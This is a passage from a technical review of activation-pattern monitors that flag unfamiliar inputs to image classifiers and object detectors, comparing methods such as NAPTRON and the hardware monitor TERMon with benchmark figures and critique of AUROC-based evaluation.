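The settings made a large difference. The supplement shows the fifth layer of a VGG-16 network trained on clothing pictures:

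| Percentile p | Accuracy against handwritten digits | Accuracy against random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 67% |
| 90 | 64% | 79% |

No single percentile was best for both, so Olber and colleagues search over layers, percentiles and pooling types, and use the second dataset's outliers to choose among them. Cheng and colleagues needed only ordinary labelled images to choose γ, but a developer using the array detector has to collect examples of novel inputs and hope that settings chosen on them also suit those the car will encounter.

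The search for settings may also have favoured the pattern detector in the comparison. Olber and colleagues ran the other detectors with the settings from their original implementations. For their own, they tried 16 combinations of tuning criterion, number of layers and voting scheme on each network, and used the best in the final comparison. A lead of 0.03 could well hold up in a new test, but a lead of 0.0006 is too small to be meaningful.

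AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms for a car. For example, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) report in *TERMon* that a score based on how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes had an AUROC of 0.836 for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers. Olber and colleagues give no catch rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, so their AUROC of 0.914 does not show how the detector would perform on the road.

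### Object detection with NAPTRON

The later paper by Olber and colleagues adapts the patterns to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The method, NAPTRON, takes a separate pattern for each box from the part of the network that classifies objects. It stores patterns by predicted class and only for correct detections, much as in the founding paper. The score is again the distance to the nearest stored pattern. Plain on-off bits worked better than percentiles here, and the second-to-last layer of the classifying part worked best.

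They tested three object detectors in two settings. In the first, the networks learned 20 classes from the VOC dataset and then processed COCO images with 80 classes. In the second, they learned four of the ten classes in BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The table compares NAPTRON with the best competing method on each measure:

| Network and setting | False positive rate, NAPTRON | False positive rate, best other | AUROC, NAPTRON | AUROC, best other |
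|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8% | 65.5% | 0.779 | 0.822 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 60.6% | 62.0% | 0.775 | 0.772 |
| FCOS, COCO | 59.8% | 69.9% | 0.777 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 76.0% | 78.4% | 0.699 | 0.725 |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 87.4% | 87.9% | 0.647 | 0.604 |
| FCOS, BDD100K | 77.9% | 83.0% | 0.698 | 0.707 |

The false positive rates are measured at a true positive rate of 95%. When the threshold classifies 95% of one group (known or unknown objects) correctly, NAPTRON misclassifies between 57% and 87% of the other. It has the lowest false positive rate in all six cases and the highest AUROC in three, but no method comes close to reliable detection. Results were worst on the driving scenes, which matter most for the monitor's original purpose.

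The paper's plot for the class "bottle" counts against the founding idea that an unseen pattern is itself a warning sign. It shows distances of roughly 175 to 325 bits, even for correctly detected bottles. Practically every pattern in the plot is new, so only the size of the distance can be informative. A diagram for this layer would need more than 300 variables and a tolerance of hundreds of bits.

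The average distance to all stored patterns worked slightly better than the smallest distance, with an AUROC of 0.773 against 0.771 in the best layer of Faster R-CNN. The average distance is the sum, over all bits, of the share of stored patterns that differ from the new pattern at that bit. A program can calculate it from how often each neuron was on, without recording which neurons were on together. In this test, storing whole combinations gave no advantage over counting each neuron separately. The result comes from one network and one pair of datasets, and nobody seems to have tried the same comparison on the digit monitor.

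### Binary and ternary patterns in 2026

Yahiaoui and colleagues use the Hamming distance only to group training images before fitting boxes, and only for fully connected networks. For the convolutional networks in their benchmark, they group images by the share of active neurons in each channel, so their published detection experiments don't test binary patterns. They compare their method with detectors such as Mahalanobis and ODIN, but cite neither the decision-diagram monitor nor the array detector.

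Sateesan and Dushku put pattern matching into hardware. Their patterns are ternary, meaning that each position holds a 0, a 1 or a free bit. The circuit stores such a pattern as two strings, a value V and a mask M that marks the fixed positions. A new pattern p matches if

(p XOR V) AND M = 0

For -10-, V could be 0100 and M would be 0110. The pattern 1101 matches because it differs from V only in the first and last bits, which M masks out.

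TERMon's bits encode eight summary numbers rather than individual neurons. These numbers include the average brightness of the image, the largest value in one layer and the top probability. Each number takes 20 bits in the unary code described earlier, for 160 bits in all, and each class has one ternary pattern that marks the accepted ranges. The monitor is therefore a box monitor in binary form, and it made exactly the same decisions as a direct check of the ranges.

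Once a processor has calculated the eight numbers, the match takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds, on a programmable chip. With a false-alarm rate of 1.03%, TERMon flagged 13.6% of the house-number images. It was much better at detecting damage to the network, flagging 88.1% of the images on average when random bit flips in the stored weights had ruined the network's accuracy.

An earlier, abandoned version of TERMon used Hamming balls that were too large. It summarised each image in 24 bits and accepted any image within a set distance of at least one of five reference patterns. Keeping false alarms low required a distance of 10 bits, and a single ball of that radius covers 27.1% of all possible patterns. Sateesan and Dushku discuss Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor as related work, but they do not compare TERMon with the decision diagram either.

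### What the diagram still offers

The diagram's clearest remaining advantage is that it lets developers calculate with whole sets of patterns. They can intersect the sets for "car" and "truck" to find every pattern that the monitor would accept under either answer. They can subtract the old set from the new one after retraining, and they can count the accepted patterns exactly at any tolerance. An array holds only the recorded patterns, so a program would have to work through the overlapping regions around those patterns to get the same results.

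Compact storage is a weaker reason to prefer the diagram. Ferreira and colleagues describe binary activations as a way to reduce a monitor's memory use, but that saving comes from storing activations as bits, which an array can also do. An array can hold free bits too if it stores a mask beside each pattern, as TERMon does. The diagram itself saves memory only if many patterns share parts that it can merge, and the merged diagram still represents the set exactly.

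The diagram also has the advantage of a short, fixed lookup path that needs no graphics processor or search through the training patterns. This could suit a small controller in a vehicle, if the monitored layer is narrow enough for developers to build the diagram.
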